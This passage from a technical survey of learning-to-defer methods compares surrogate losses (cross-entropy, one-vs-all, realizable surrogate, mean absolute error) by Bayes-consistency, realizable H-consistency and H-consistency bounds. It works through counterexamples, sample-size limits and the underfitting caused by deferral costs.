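In 2026, Montreuil and colleagues removed the remaining link between the class scores and the expert's estimate by using an ordinary softmax for the classes and a separate logistic output for each expert. They compare the resulting probabilities directly. For a single expert, this method is the confidence comparison with one shared network. The class estimates sum to 1, as they do in asymmetric softmax, and, as in the one-vs-all loss, the expert's answers do not directly affect the class scores. The optimal outputs are again the true probabilities, but the main experiments report accuracy and regret, not ECE.

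*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) obtains a guarantee without minimizing a deferral loss. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's output into a set of labels. With suitable held-out data, the set contains the correct label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where the user chooses $\alpha$. If the set has exactly one label, the model answers. Otherwise, the system chooses an expert based on the labels in the set and records of each expert's past mistakes.

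This guarantee applies to the model's label sets and doesn't measure how likely the expert is to be right. It is also an average over all cases, including those deferred to an expert. Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and half of the sets contain every label, so they are always correct. If the other half contain one label each, they could be correct only 80% of the time and the average would still be 90%.

Both approaches learn from records that exist before deployment. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) instead studies a system that uses expert feedback during deployment to learn how accurate a fixed language model is. This could help when the old records do not represent the new cases.

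The expert may also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) considers this problem and presents the cross-entropy surrogate. If the expert's accuracy in the running example fell from 0.6 to 0.45, the best decision would switch from deferring to predicting class 1. A model trained on the old records with any of these losses would still estimate 0.6 and defer.

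## Guarantees when the model class is limited

Bayes-consistency gives no guarantee when training searches only a limited family $\mathcal H$ of score functions, such as linear functions or networks of a fixed size. Data are realizable for $\mathcal H$ if some function in $\mathcal H$ has zero deferral loss. The classifier and the expert may each be wrong on many inputs, as long as the deferral rule always picks one that is right.

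A surrogate is realizable $\mathcal H$-consistent if minimizing it within $\mathcal H$ gives zero deferral loss on all data for which some rule in $\mathcal H$ has zero deferral loss. If no rule in $\mathcal H$ attains the minimum, the deferral loss must approach zero as the surrogate loss approaches its infimum over $\mathcal H$. Like Bayes-consistency, this property concerns the true distribution and assumes that training finds the global minimum. It does not cover data on which every rule in $\mathcal H$ makes some errors.

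### How the cross-entropy surrogate misses a perfect rule

Multiplying all the scores of a perfect rule by a number $u>1$ keeps them in the same order, so the decisions don't change, but it moves the softmax output of the chosen option toward 1 and the others toward 0. In ordinary classification, a large enough $u$ brings the cross-entropy of a perfect model as close to zero as we like. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore finds a perfect model if the family has one and allows this scaling.

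With deferral, the loss on a case that the expert gets right is $-\log p_y-\log p_\perp$, which is never below $2\log 2\approx1.39$. If the rule defers on such a case and the defer score is 1 higher than the true class's score, then multiplying all scores by $u$ gives $p_y\le e^{-u}$ and a loss of at least $u$. If the rule correctly answers the case itself, scaling shrinks $p_\perp$, and the loss also grows without limit. To keep the surrogate low, a perfect rule therefore needs a small difference between the true class's score and the defer score wherever the expert is right. In a limited model class, this may force small score differences everywhere.

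Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that when the model class is limited, the surrogate loss can be lower for a worse rule. Their example has three classes and four regions of inputs, and the expert is right in only one region. Each of the four scores (one per class and one for deferring) takes some value $s$ in a single region and 0 in the other three. Training chooses $s$ and the region for each score. The system defers only if the defer score is strictly the highest, and it breaks ties between classes at random.

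| Region | Label | Expert | High scores, perfect rule | High scores, alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | right | defer | class 1 and defer |
| B | 2 | wrong | class 2 | class 2 |
| C | 1 | wrong | class 1 | none |
| D | 3 | wrong | class 3 | class 3 |

The perfect rule leaves region A to the expert, so class 1 can have its high score in C. The alternative has that high score in A, where the expert was already right, and can only guess in C. Mozannar and colleagues make region A somewhat more common than C, but the alternative has the lower cross-entropy surrogate loss even when the two regions are equally common. The perfect rule's lowest loss is then 0.90, at $s\approx2.5$, while the alternative's loss approaches 0.69 as $s$ grows, although it is wrong on a sixth of all cases.

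This does not contradict Bayes-consistency. Unrestricted functions could bring the surrogate loss down to 0.35, and any that came close to it would make almost no errors. But they would have to score class 1 highly in both A and C, which this family does not allow.

Putting less weight on the label, as in Mozannar and Sontag's variant with $\alpha=0$, removes only half of the problem. When the expert is right, the loss becomes $-\log p_\perp$, which no longer penalizes deferring but heavily penalizes a confident, correct answer from the classifier. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) note that the one-vs-all loss is not realizable $\mathcal H$-consistent either.

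The mixture loss of Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, by contrast, is realizable $\mathcal H$-consistent, according to Mozannar and colleagues, but not Bayes-consistent, so neither kind of consistency implies the other. A perfect rule can bring the mixture loss to zero because the classifier's loss has no weight when the rejector fully favors the expert.

### A surrogate that a perfect rule can bring to zero

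The realizable surrogate of Mozannar and colleagues has no such floor:

$$L_{\text{RS}}=-2\log_2\!\big(p_y(x)+\mathbf 1[m=y]\,p_\perp(x)\big).$$

The outputs again come from a softmax over all $K+1$ scores. If a system picked an option at random, using these outputs as probabilities, the expression inside the logarithm would be its chance of being right on this case. Picking the true class is always right, and picking "defer" is right only when the expert is.

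The derivation starts from the goal of maximizing the average chance of a correct answer, then replaces the logarithm of that average with the average of the logarithms. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so training raises a lower bound on log accuracy. The paper states this inequality in the wrong direction, but the loss and the theorem about it do not depend on that step.

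The proof that the loss is realizable $\mathcal H$-consistent has two parts. First, the loss is never smaller than the deferral loss. There are two situations in which the system makes a mistake:

- If the expert is wrong, some option other than the true class has the highest score. Then $p_y\le1/2$ and the loss is at least 2.
- If the expert is right but the system answers with a wrong class, that class has a higher output than both the true class and "defer". These two outputs then add up to at most $2/3$, so the loss is at least $-2\log_2(2/3)\approx1.17$.

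The second situation is the reason for the factor of 2, since $-\log_2(2/3)$ alone is only 0.58.

The second part uses scaling. Let $g^*$ be a perfect rule in $\mathcal H$ whose chosen option always has strictly the highest score. If $g^*$ defers on a case, the expert is right and $p_\perp$ approaches 1 as we scale up the scores. If $g^*$ answers, $p_y$ approaches 1. The sum inside the logarithm approaches 1 in both situations, so the loss approaches zero. For the minimizer $\hat g$ of the expected loss $R_{\text{RS}}$, this gives

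$$R_{\text{def}}(\hat g)\;\le\;R_{\text{RS}}(\hat g)\;\le\;R_{\text{RS}}(u\,g^*)\;\longrightarrow\;0\quad\text{as }u\to\infty.$$

Softmax outputs are always below 1 for finite scores, so the surrogate loss is never exactly zero. The first inequality is still useful when the loss is close to zero. For example, an expected surrogate loss of 0.01 guarantees a system error of at most 1%.

In the four-region example, the perfect rule's loss now falls to 0 as $s$ grows. The alternative's loss stays above 1, because all four outputs in region C equal 1/4.

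The second inequality requires $u\,g^*$ to belong to $\mathcal H$. Mozannar and colleagues therefore assume that the family is closed under scaling, meaning multiplying a member's scores by any number gives another member. Linear functions have this property, and so do standard ReLU networks, since we can rescale the last layer. A family with a fixed limit on the size of its weights is not closed under scaling. Strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights, can have a similar effect in practice by keeping the scores from growing large enough during training.

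Mozannar and colleagues give a variant that compares the defer score with zero, for applications that need a linear rejector to be a single halfspace. They preferred the original form because it performed better in their experiments.

### What the classifier no longer has to learn

When the expert is right, the realizable surrogate depends only on the sum $p_y+p_\perp$. If the model outputs 0.98 for "defer" and 0.01 for the true class, the cross-entropy surrogate gives a loss of 4.63, nearly all of it because the classifier doesn't fit the label. The realizable surrogate gives a loss of 0.03. The classifier can then use its limited capacity on cases that the expert gets wrong.

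The gradient also favors this division of labor. On a case the expert gets right, a gradient step raises the true class's score in proportion to $p_y$ and the defer score in proportion to $p_\perp$. If $p_y = 0.2$ and $p_\perp = 0.6$, the defer score rises three times as fast. The gap between the two scores therefore tends to widen, so the starting point can affect which cases the classifier learns.

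This dependence on the starting point is possible because the loss is not convex. In a two-class example where the expert is right and the wrong class's score is fixed at 0, the loss is about 0.02 when the true class has a score of 5 and deferring has a score of $-5$. Swapping these two scores gives the same loss. At the midpoint between the two settings, all three scores are 0 and the loss is 1.17, but a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

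The loss is convex in each score separately only when the expert is wrong, although Mozannar and colleagues describe it as convex in each score without this condition. When the expert is right, the loss falls from one finite limit to another as $g_y$ increases with the other scores fixed, which is impossible for a convex function. Some non-convexity was unavoidable, because the hardness theorem rules out a jointly convex loss with a guarantee for linear models.

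### An extra term for the classifier

A classifier trained this way may be poor on the cases that the system defers. That matters if the expert is sometimes unavailable. It can also waste data, because labels on deferred cases could help a large network learn features that are useful elsewhere. Mozannar and colleagues therefore propose a second version of the loss, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

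$$L_{\text{RS}}^{\lambda}=-\lambda\log\big(p_y+\mathbf 1[m=y]\,p_\perp\big)-(1-\lambda)\log\frac{\exp(g_y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(g_k)}.$$

The second term is ordinary cross-entropy for the classifier. It leaves out the defer score and applies to every case, including those the system defers.

For any $\lambda<1$, this loses the realizable guarantee. Suppose, for example, that regions A, B, C and D in the earlier example contain 40%, 25%, 10% and 25% of cases, and that $\lambda=1/2$. The perfect rule gives all three classes equal scores in region A, so the new term adds a loss there that scaling the scores cannot remove. With natural logarithms, the perfect rule's total loss can fall only to 0.22, compared with 0.12 for the alternative rule.

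The alternative has a system accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 100% for the perfect rule. But if its classifier answered everything alone, its accuracy would be 93.3%, compared with 73.3% for the perfect rule's classifier. The extra term therefore lowers the system's accuracy somewhat but makes the classifier more useful without the expert.

Because the guarantee no longer holds, Mozannar and colleagues also tune the deferral threshold on validation data, as Mozannar and Sontag did for their variant. Tuning can correct a tendency to defer too often or too rarely, but it can't restore the guarantee. In region C, the alternative rule has four equal scores and the expert is wrong, so no threshold helps.

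They also chose $\lambda$ on validation data, so their 2023 results on real data are mostly evidence about the adjusted loss, not the one in the theorem.

### The open question and a broader family

Mozannar and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the realizable surrogate is Bayes-consistent. They left open whether any loss could have both properties. In 2024, Mao, Mohri and Zhong approached the problem by rewriting the deferral loss. With $k$ again the option that the system chooses and $\kappa(x,y)$ the cost of deferring, the deferral loss is

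$$\kappa\,\mathbf 1[k\ne y]+(1-\kappa)\,\mathbf 1[k\ne y\text{ and }k\ne\perp].$$

The formula is easy to check for each possible choice:

| Choice | First indicator | Second indicator | Deferral loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 1 | 0 | $\kappa$ |
| Wrong class | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 2023 version used the indicators $\mathbf 1[k\neq y]$ and $\mathbf 1[k\neq\perp]$ and then subtracted a constant. At least one of these indicators is always 1, which causes the floor in the cross-entropy surrogate. In the new version, every indicator with a positive weight is zero whenever the system's choice has zero loss.

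To get a trainable loss, they replace each indicator with a decreasing function $\Psi$ of the outputs that would make it zero:

$$L_\Psi=\kappa\,\Psi(p_y)+(1-\kappa)\,\Psi(p_y+p_\perp).$$

The choices considered for $\Psi(t)$ are $-\log t$, $1-t$, and the functions $(1-t^{\rho})/\rho$ with $0<\rho<1$, which lie between the two. When $\Psi(t)=-\log t$ and the expert has no fee, $L_\Psi$ equals the realizable surrogate up to a constant factor.

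The whole family is realizable $\mathcal H$-consistent if $\mathcal H$ is closed under scaling, $\Psi(2/3)>0$, and $\Psi(t)$ approaches 0 as $t$ approaches 1. The proof has the same two steps as before. A wrong class can have the highest score only if $p_y\le 1/2$ and $p_y+p_\perp\le2/3$, so the surrogate loss is at least $\Psi(2/3)$. If the system defers, $p_y\le1/2$ and the surrogate loss is at least $\kappa\,\Psi(2/3)$. The deferral loss is therefore at most $L_\Psi/\Psi(2/3)$. Scaling up the scores of a perfect rule brings $L_\Psi$ to zero.

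Allowing general costs extends this guarantee less than it may seem to, because a rule with zero deferral loss can never defer if every deferral has a positive cost. In that case, the guarantee covers only data that some classifier in the family could classify without error on its own.

### The member with both guarantees

With $\Psi(t)=1-t$, the loss simplifies to

$$L_\Psi=1-p_y-(1-\kappa)\,p_\perp.$$

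For an expert with deferral cost $c$, its average at a fixed $x$ is

$$1-\sum_{y=1}^{K}\eta_y(x)\,p_y(x)-\big(a(x)-c\big)\,p_\perp(x).$$

This surrogate loss is the expected deferral loss of a system that picks each option with probability equal to its output. It is smallest when all the probability is on the best option, as in the Bayes rule. The option with the highest score always has an output of at least $1/(K+1)$, so if its expected deferral loss is $\delta$ higher than the best option's, the surrogate loss is at least $\delta/(K+1)$ above its minimum. Driving the excess surrogate loss to zero therefore also drives the excess deferral loss to zero.

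This loss is both Bayes-consistent and realizable $\mathcal H$-consistent, which settles the open question of whether such a loss exists. The argument for Bayes-consistency works for any deferral cost, even when a fee and an error together cost more than 1. Liu and colleagues (2026) credit the 2024 paper with losses that have both properties, which is correct for $\Psi(t)=1-t$.

### The realizable surrogate and the Bayes rule

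The logarithmic member is more difficult. Take the running example, with class probabilities $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, and suppose the expert is right with probability $a=0.6$ whatever the label is. Setting the derivatives of the expected loss to zero gives, for each class $y$,

$$\eta_y\left(\frac{1-a}{p_y}+\frac{a}{p_y+p_\perp}\right)=1.$$

With the requirement that the outputs sum to 1, these equations have the solution

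$$(0.345,\;0.179,\;0.107,\;0.370),$$

up to rounding. The defer output is the largest, so the system correctly defers.

But the margin is narrow. If the expert's accuracy falls to 0.55, the outputs become about $(0.379,0.202,0.122,0.297)$. The system then answers with class 1, which is right 50% of the time, although the expert would be right 55% of the time. In this example, a system trained with this loss defers only once the expert's accuracy exceeds about 0.59, whereas the Bayes rule defers from 0.5.

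The expert's accuracy is also harder to recover than with the cross-entropy surrogate. The formula $p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$ gives 0.59 in the first case, which happens to be close to the correct value of 0.6, but 0.42 in the second, where the correct value is 0.55. No other formula would work in general, because experts with different accuracies can produce the same outputs. With two classes of probability 0.6 and 0.4 and an expert who is right 70% of the time on each, the optimal outputs are $(0.391,0.222,0.386)$. The same outputs are optimal if the class probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31 and the expert is right on 87% of the first class and 45% of the second, or 74% overall.

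Mao, Mohri and Zhong do not claim Bayes-consistency for $-\log t$ in this setting. Their theorem for this function assumes that $x$ fully determines the expert's answer. An expert who has side information or errs at random gives different answers for the same $x$. Averaging over those answers turns the expert's error into a general cost, for which they prove Bayes-consistency only with $\Psi(t)=1-t$. Requiring the expert's answer to depend only on $x$ is a severe restriction, because such an expert can never be more accurate than the best unrestricted classifier.

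Even with this restriction, the claim for $-\log t$ fails. Suppose class 1 has probability 0.6, class 2 has probability 0.4, and the expert always answers class 1. The expected loss is then

$$-0.6\log(p_1+p_\perp)-0.4\log p_2,$$

which is smallest whenever $p_2=0.4$ and $p_1+p_\perp=0.6$, however the 0.6 is divided. One minimizer has $p_1=p_\perp=0.3$. Class 2 then has the highest output, and the system is right 40% of the time, although class 1 and the expert would each be right 60% of the time.

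Gradient descent can reach this solution. If $g_1$ and $g_\perp$ start equal, their gradients are also equal, so the two scores stay equal. The published proof covers the case where the expert names the likeliest class by analogy with the case where the expert names another class, but it relies on an inequality that holds only in the second case.

This particular failure requires noisy labels. If the most likely class is at least twice as probable as any other, then at any minimizer, one of the two options that share its probability has an output at least as high as that of every other class. The flaw may therefore have little effect on data where the input nearly determines the label. It also doesn't affect the realizable guarantee, because that guarantee concerns only data on which a perfect rule exists.

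The functions between $-\log t$ and $1-t$ have a milder form of the problem. With class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and an expert who is equally accurate on both labels, the system should defer once the expert's accuracy exceeds 0.6. With $-\log t$, it does not defer until the expert's accuracy reaches about 0.70, and with $\rho=0.7$, until about 0.61. Some gap remains for every $\rho<1$ because, at an expert accuracy of exactly 0.6, the output for class 1 is 1/2 and class 2 takes part of the rest, which leaves the defer output below 1/2.

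Using $1-t$ closes the gap but makes training harder. When the expert is wrong, the gradient for the true class's score has size $p_y(1-p_y)$, compared with $1-p_y$ for the logarithm. If the true class has an output of 0.01, its gradient is a hundred times weaker than with the logarithm, so the cases that most need correction contribute little to training. The outputs at the optimum also don't estimate probabilities, since the defer output approaches 1 whenever deferring is best, whether the expert is right 60% or 90% of the time. Mao, Mohri and Zhong used both $\rho=0.7$ and $1-t$ in their 2024 experiments, and neither was more accurate on every dataset.

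## How much deferral error a given surrogate error allows

Bayes-consistency and realizable consistency describe what happens as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum, but training usually ends before reaching it. An H-consistency bound limits the excess deferral loss of every model in a family $\mathcal H$, however well trained, to at most a function of the model's excess surrogate loss. Awasthi and colleagues introduced such bounds for ordinary classification in 2022, and Mao and colleagues proved them for deferral in 2023.

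### The terms of the bound

Let $R^*_{\text{def}}(\mathcal H)$ and $R^*_{\text{sur}}(\mathcal H)$ be the lowest expected losses that models in $\mathcal H$ can approach. For every model $g$ in $\mathcal H$ and every distribution of cases, the bound is

$$R_{\text{def}}(g)-R^*_{\text{def}}(\mathcal H)+\mathcal M_{\text{def}}(\mathcal H)\;\le\;\Gamma\big(R_{\text{sur}}(g)-R^*_{\text{sur}}(\mathcal H)+\mathcal M_{\text{sur}}(\mathcal H)\big).$$

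The first two terms on the left are the model's excess deferral loss, and the first two inside the brackets are its excess surrogate loss. The function $\Gamma$ is concave, never decreases, and goes to zero with its argument. The remaining term on each side is a minimizability gap. For a loss $L$ it is

$$\mathcal M_L(\mathcal H)=R^*_L(\mathcal H)-\mathbb E_x\Big[\inf_{g\in\mathcal H}\mathbb E\big[L(g)\mid x\big]\Big].$$

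The first term uses one model for all inputs, while the second uses the best member of $\mathcal H$ separately at each input. Separate choices are at least as good, so the gap is never negative. It is zero for unrestricted functions and whenever the best loss in $\mathcal H$ equals the best unrestricted loss.

A large surrogate gap weakens the bound because a model with no excess surrogate loss may still have an excess deferral loss of up to $\Gamma(\mathcal M_{\text{sur}})-\mathcal M_{\text{def}}$. In the four-region example of the previous section, with equally common regions, the lowest cross-entropy surrogate loss in the family is 0.69. Choosing separately in each region would lower it to 0.35, so the gap is about 0.35. For this surrogate and one expert, Mao and colleagues proved the bound with $\Gamma(t)=2\sqrt{2t}$, which gives 1.67 here. Since no error rate exceeds 1, the bound rules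 nothing out, including the rule that minimizes the surrogate loss. In region C, that rule guesses among the three classes and is wrong two thirds of the time, so these errors make up a sixth of all cases.

The bound depends less on $\mathcal H$ than it appears to. On each side, $R^*(\mathcal H)$ appears in the excess loss and in the gap with opposite signs, so it cancels. This leaves the model's loss minus the average over inputs of the lowest loss that $\mathcal H$ allows at each one. The bounds of 2024 assume that the scores at any input can take any combination of real values, as is true of linear functions and of neural networks with unlimited weights. The lowest loss at each input is then the same as for unrestricted functions, so the bound for linear models is the unrestricted bound with its terms rearranged.

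The minimizability gap matters when the family limits the size of the scores. Mao and colleagues give an example with two classes, the exponential loss $e^{-yg(x)}$, and scores between $-\Lambda$ and $\Lambda$. If the input determines the label, every model has a loss of at least $e^{-\Lambda}$ on every case. A comparison with unrestricted functions counts this minimum loss as error, while the minimizability gap excludes it. The difference is 0.37 for $\Lambda=1$ and less than 0.01 for $\Lambda=5$.

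### Where the square root comes from

It is enough to prove a bound at each input, because $\Gamma$ is concave and Jensen's inequality then extends the result to averages. For the cross-entropy surrogate, the excess loss $\Delta$ at one input is $(1+a)$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal outputs $t$ and the model's outputs $p$. Suppose the system picks an option whose chance of being right is $\delta$ below the best. The ideal outputs for these two options differ by $\delta/(1+a)$, but the model's outputs rank them the other way or tie them. The absolute differences between $t$ and $p$ must therefore add up to at least $\delta/(1+a)$. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a minimum for the divergence, which gives

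$$\delta\le\sqrt{2(1+a)\Delta}\le 2\sqrt{\Delta}.$$

The constant is slightly better than in the general theorem of Mao and colleagues.

A very small excess surrogate loss can come with a noticeable loss of accuracy. In the running example, the ideal outputs are $(0.3125, 0.1875, 0.125, 0.375)$ and the system should defer. The smallest increase in surrogate loss that makes the outputs for class 1 and deferral equal is only 0.0046, with both at 0.344. If the system then answers with class 1, it is right 50% of the time instead of 60%. The bound $2\sqrt\Delta$ allows a loss of 13.5 percentage points, not far above the actual 10.

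### The rates of the 2024 family

In 2024, Mao, Mohri and Zhong gave three rates for their family of losses, which replaces the indicators in the deferral loss with a decreasing function $\Psi$. In the table, $t$ is the excess surrogate loss plus its gap, and $K$ is the number of classes. The percentages are the resulting upper bounds on the excess deferral loss plus its gap.

| Loss | $\Gamma(t)$ | $t=0.01$, $K=10$ | $t=0.001$, $K=10$ | $t=0.001$, $K=100$ |
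|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, $\Psi=-\log u$ | $\sqrt{2t}$ | 14.1% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Generalized cross-entropy, $\Psi=(1-u^{\rho})/\rho$ with $\rho=0.7$ | $\sqrt{2(K+1)^{\rho}\,t}$ | 32.7% | 10.4% | 22.5% |
| Mean absolute error, $\Psi=1-u$ | $(K+1)\,t$ | 11.0% | 1.1% | 10.1% |

The paper's appendix states slightly different constants, but its proofs give these. The linear limit shrinks fastest as $t$ falls, but its factor, $K+1$, grows with the number of classes $K$. The limit is therefore lower than $\sqrt{2t}$ only when $t$ is below $2/(K+1)^2$, which is about 0.017 for 10 classes and 0.0002 for 100. The factor is also larger than necessary for a confident model, because it covers the case where all outputs are nearly equal. If the chosen option always has an output of at least 0.9, a factor of $1/0.9\approx1.1$ is enough.

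Of these bounds, only the linear one holds for every expert. The previous section described an expert who always names class 1, which has probability 0.6, and a minimizer of the logarithmic loss that predicts class 2. In that example, the excess surrogate loss and both gaps are zero for unrestricted functions, so the bound $\sqrt{2t}$ is zero, but the excess deferral loss is 0.2. Generalized cross-entropy with $\rho=0.7$ fails in the same way if class 1 has probability 0.54. One minimizer has outputs of about 0.32 for class 1, 0.37 for class 2 and 0.32 for deferring, and its excess deferral loss is 0.08. The cross-entropy surrogate and the asymmetric softmax have square-root rates that hold for every expert.

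### Comparing rates across losses

The same value of $t$ means different things for different losses. Suppose a model in the running example gives class 3 an output of 0.97 and every other option 0.01. Its excess loss is 4.37 with the cross-entropy surrogate but 0.39 with mean absolute error, which never exceeds 1. Rescaling a loss also changes its excess, even though the minimizers stay the same. For example, the realizable surrogate of Mozannar and colleagues is about 2.9 times the logarithmic loss with natural logarithms, so its excess is about 2.9 times as large for the same model.

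A surrogate with a linear rate can also be harder to train. For the model just described, the gradient that raises the defer score has size 0.58 with the cross-entropy surrogate and 0.004 with mean absolute error, so gradient descent on mean absolute error may hardly move from this bad solution. If training stalls there, the linear bound is $4\times0.39=1.56$, which is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Mean absolute error is also not convex.

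Mean absolute error's advantage in rate did not show up clearly in the 2024 experiments of Mao, Mohri and Zhong. Training with it gave a system accuracy 0.14 percentage points higher than training with the realizable surrogate on hate speech data, 0.83 points higher on criminal recidivism data and 0.06 points lower on CIFAR-10H. These figures compare averages over three runs, and the realizable surrogate's standard deviation on the recidivism data was 2.27 points.

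Some convex losses have linear rates too. For example, Mao and colleagues proved a bound with $\Gamma(t)=t$, for any number of classes, for the hinge loss with scores that must sum to zero. But by the hardness theorem, a convex loss cannot also guarantee a perfect rule for realizable linear data unless NP = RP.

The square root is a worst case, caused by inputs where the best two options are almost equally good. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove a better rate when such inputs are rare. They define the margin at $x$ as the difference in expected loss between the best option and the next best. If the probability of a margin below $u$ is at most a constant times $u^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$, the rate improves from $t^{1/2}$ to $t^{1/(2-\alpha)}$, up to a constant. The better rate also requires the best deferral loss in $\mathcal H$ to equal that of the Bayes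 rule.

The extreme case is easy to check for the cross-entropy surrogate. If the margin is at least $\gamma$ everywhere, every wrong choice costs $\delta\ge\gamma$, so

$$\delta\le\frac{\delta^2}{\gamma}\le\frac{4\Delta}{\gamma}.$$

The bound is now linear in the surrogate error, but with a margin of 0.1 the factor is 40. At an average excess surrogate error of 0.001, the linear bound lowers the limit on deferral error from 6.3 to 4 percentage points.

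### Neither guarantee implies the other

In ordinary classification, an H-consistency bound for a loss such as cross-entropy implies realizable consistency. If a perfect model exists and the family is closed under scaling, scaling up the perfect model's scores brings the surrogate loss to zero. Both $R^*_{\text{sur}}(\mathcal H)$ and the gap are then zero, so a model with no excess surrogate loss makes no errors.

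This argument fails for deferral when a perfect rule cannot bring the surrogate loss to zero. The cross-entropy surrogate is at least $2\log2$ on every case that the expert gets right. The gap of 0.35 in the four-region example shows that this surrogate is not realizable $\mathcal H$-consistent, even though it has a bound on deferral error.

The reverse implication fails for the mixture loss of Madras and colleagues, which is realizable $\mathcal H$-consistent but not Bayes-consistent. This loss has no bound that holds for all measurable functions, because such a bound would imply Bayes-consistency.

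The guarantees for a single expert are as follows:

| Loss | Bayes-consistent | H-consistency bound | Realizable $\mathcal H$-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy surrogate | Yes | Square root | No |
| One-vs-all (Verma and Nalisnick) | Yes | Square root | No |
| Asymmetric softmax | Yes | Square root | No |
| Mixture loss (Madras and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
| Realizable surrogate, $\Psi=-\log u$ | Not for all experts | Not for all experts | Yes |
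| Generalized cross-entropy, $0<\rho<1$ | Not for all experts | Not for all experts | Yes |
| Mean absolute error, $\Psi=1-u$ | Yes | Linear | Yes |

The 2024 paper states that the last three losses have all three properties when the expert charges no fee, but the counterexamples above rule this out for all but mean absolute error. The "no" for the asymmetric softmax comes from the four-region example. Its loss includes ordinary cross-entropy on every label, so if region A is more common than region C, fitting the label in A lowers the loss more than fitting it in C. Minimizing the loss therefore again fails to select the perfect rule.

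### Several experts and changing experts

Mao and colleagues (2025) proved that mean absolute error keeps both guarantees when there are several experts. With $J$ experts, the factor in the linear bound becomes $K+J$, which is 12 for ten classes and two experts.

Their theorem on realizable consistency excludes the logarithmic loss once there are two or more experts. Their formula subtracts a term when several experts are right. When two experts are right, the logarithmic loss falls without limit as both their outputs approach 1/2. The theorem does include generalized cross-entropy, which has a milder form of the same problem. With $\rho=0.7$, splitting the output equally between two correct experts gives a loss of $-0.33$, while the loss of a perfect rule that commits to one of them approaches 0. In a limited family of rules, one with many such ties can therefore have a lower surrogate loss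 than a perfect rule and still make errors elsewhere. Mean absolute error avoids this because it equals the total output on wrong options, which cannot be negative.

Mao's dissertation, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), collects H-consistency bounds for rejection at a fixed cost, deferral to several experts, two-stage training, and regression.

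These bounds assume a fixed distribution of cases and a fixed set of experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. Cases arrive one at a time, the set of available experts changes, and the experts' accuracy can drift. After each decision, the system learns only whether the chosen class or expert was right. To learn about other options, it sometimes picks one at random, with a probability that falls to 10% by round 1,000.

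Dang and colleagues measure performance by regret, the system's total deferral loss minus that of the best fixed linear rule in hindsight. They add up the excess losses and gaps over all rounds, plus the loss from the random choices. With the hinge loss, whose rate is linear, they show that expected regret after $T$ rounds grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$. The bound on average regret per round therefore falls as $T^{-1/3}$, so reducing that bound to a tenth takes a thousand times as many rounds.

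This result assumes that the surrogate gap is zero, meaning that a single linear rule has the lowest possible surrogate loss in every round. Otherwise the gap adds to the bound on total regret, and if the gap grows in proportion to $T$, the bound on average regret no longer goes to zero.

Dang and colleagues also prove a faster rate of $\sqrt T$ when, in every round, one option has a normalized weight of at least $1-1/\sqrt T$. For a single expert with no fee, the normalized weights are $\eta_y/(1+a)$ for class $y$ and $a/(1+a)$ for the expert. An expert's weight never exceeds 1/2, so the best option is always a class, and the faster rate covers only streams where deferring is never worthwhile. For 10,000 rounds, the condition also requires the available experts' accuracies, minus any fees, to add up to about 1% or less. Dang and colleagues describe the condition as theoretical and do not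 claim that their experiments satisfy it.

### Sample size and optimization

An H-consistency bound takes the excess surrogate loss as given. It does not indicate how many cases are needed to make that excess small. In 2023, Mao and colleagues added this step for the model $\hat g$ with the lowest surrogate loss on $N$ training cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{sur}}(\hat g)-R^*_{\text{sur}}(\mathcal H)\le 4\,\mathfrak R_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

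where $\mathfrak R_N$ is the Rademacher complexity of the surrogate losses that the family can produce, and $B$ is an upper limit on the loss. Both terms typically fall as $1/\sqrt N$. A square-root bound then makes the deferral error fall only as $N^{-1/4}$, which matches the requirement of about $1/\epsilon^4$ cases that Charusaie and colleagues found for the cross-entropy surrogate. With a linear bound, about $1/\epsilon^2$ cases are enough.

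These guarantees are weak at ordinary sample sizes. For mean absolute error, $B=1$, so with 10,000 cases, ten classes and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.027. Multiplying it by 11 gives 30 percentage points of possible excess error, before counting the family's complexity or the gap. Reducing this term's contribution to 1 point would take about 9 million cases.

The sample bound also assumes that training finds the lowest surrogate loss on the training cases. For mean absolute error and linear models, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee this on realizable data unless NP = RP, because a nearly minimal loss would mean almost no system error, and a system with so little error is computationally hard to find. Practitioners usually cannot check how close training came either, since the lowest achievable surrogate loss is unknown.

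## How a deferral cost makes the classifier underfit

Adding a deferral cost, a penalty for consulting the expert, is enough to make a Bayes-consistent loss train a poor classifier. Such costs are common in practice, for example when the expert is a larger model that uses more computing power. The problem went unnoticed at first because the original tests of the cross-entropy surrogate and the one-vs-all loss included no deferral cost.

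### The 2022 experiment

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found the problem on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-8 as the classifier and a ResNet-32 as the expert. ResNets are a standard family of image-recognition networks, and the number is how many layers the network has. They varied the deferral cost $c$ from 0 to 1, trained the classifier with the cross-entropy surrogate at each value, and measured its accuracy without the expert.

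As $c$ rose, accuracy on the training images fell markedly. The paper plots this drop but gives no exact values. An overfitted network would do well on its training images, so this was underfitting. The outputs also became more even, and their entropy rose steadily with $c$. *Knowing what you don't know* (Narasimhan, 2023) describes the predictions as "highly uniform".

In other tests from 2022, the expert was a network trained on only some of the classes, such as the dogs in the ImageNet photo collection. When the deferral cost was high, systems trained with the cross-entropy or one-vs-all loss were also much less accurate overall than the same small network trained alone with ordinary cross-entropy, without deferral.

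### Where the extra weight comes from

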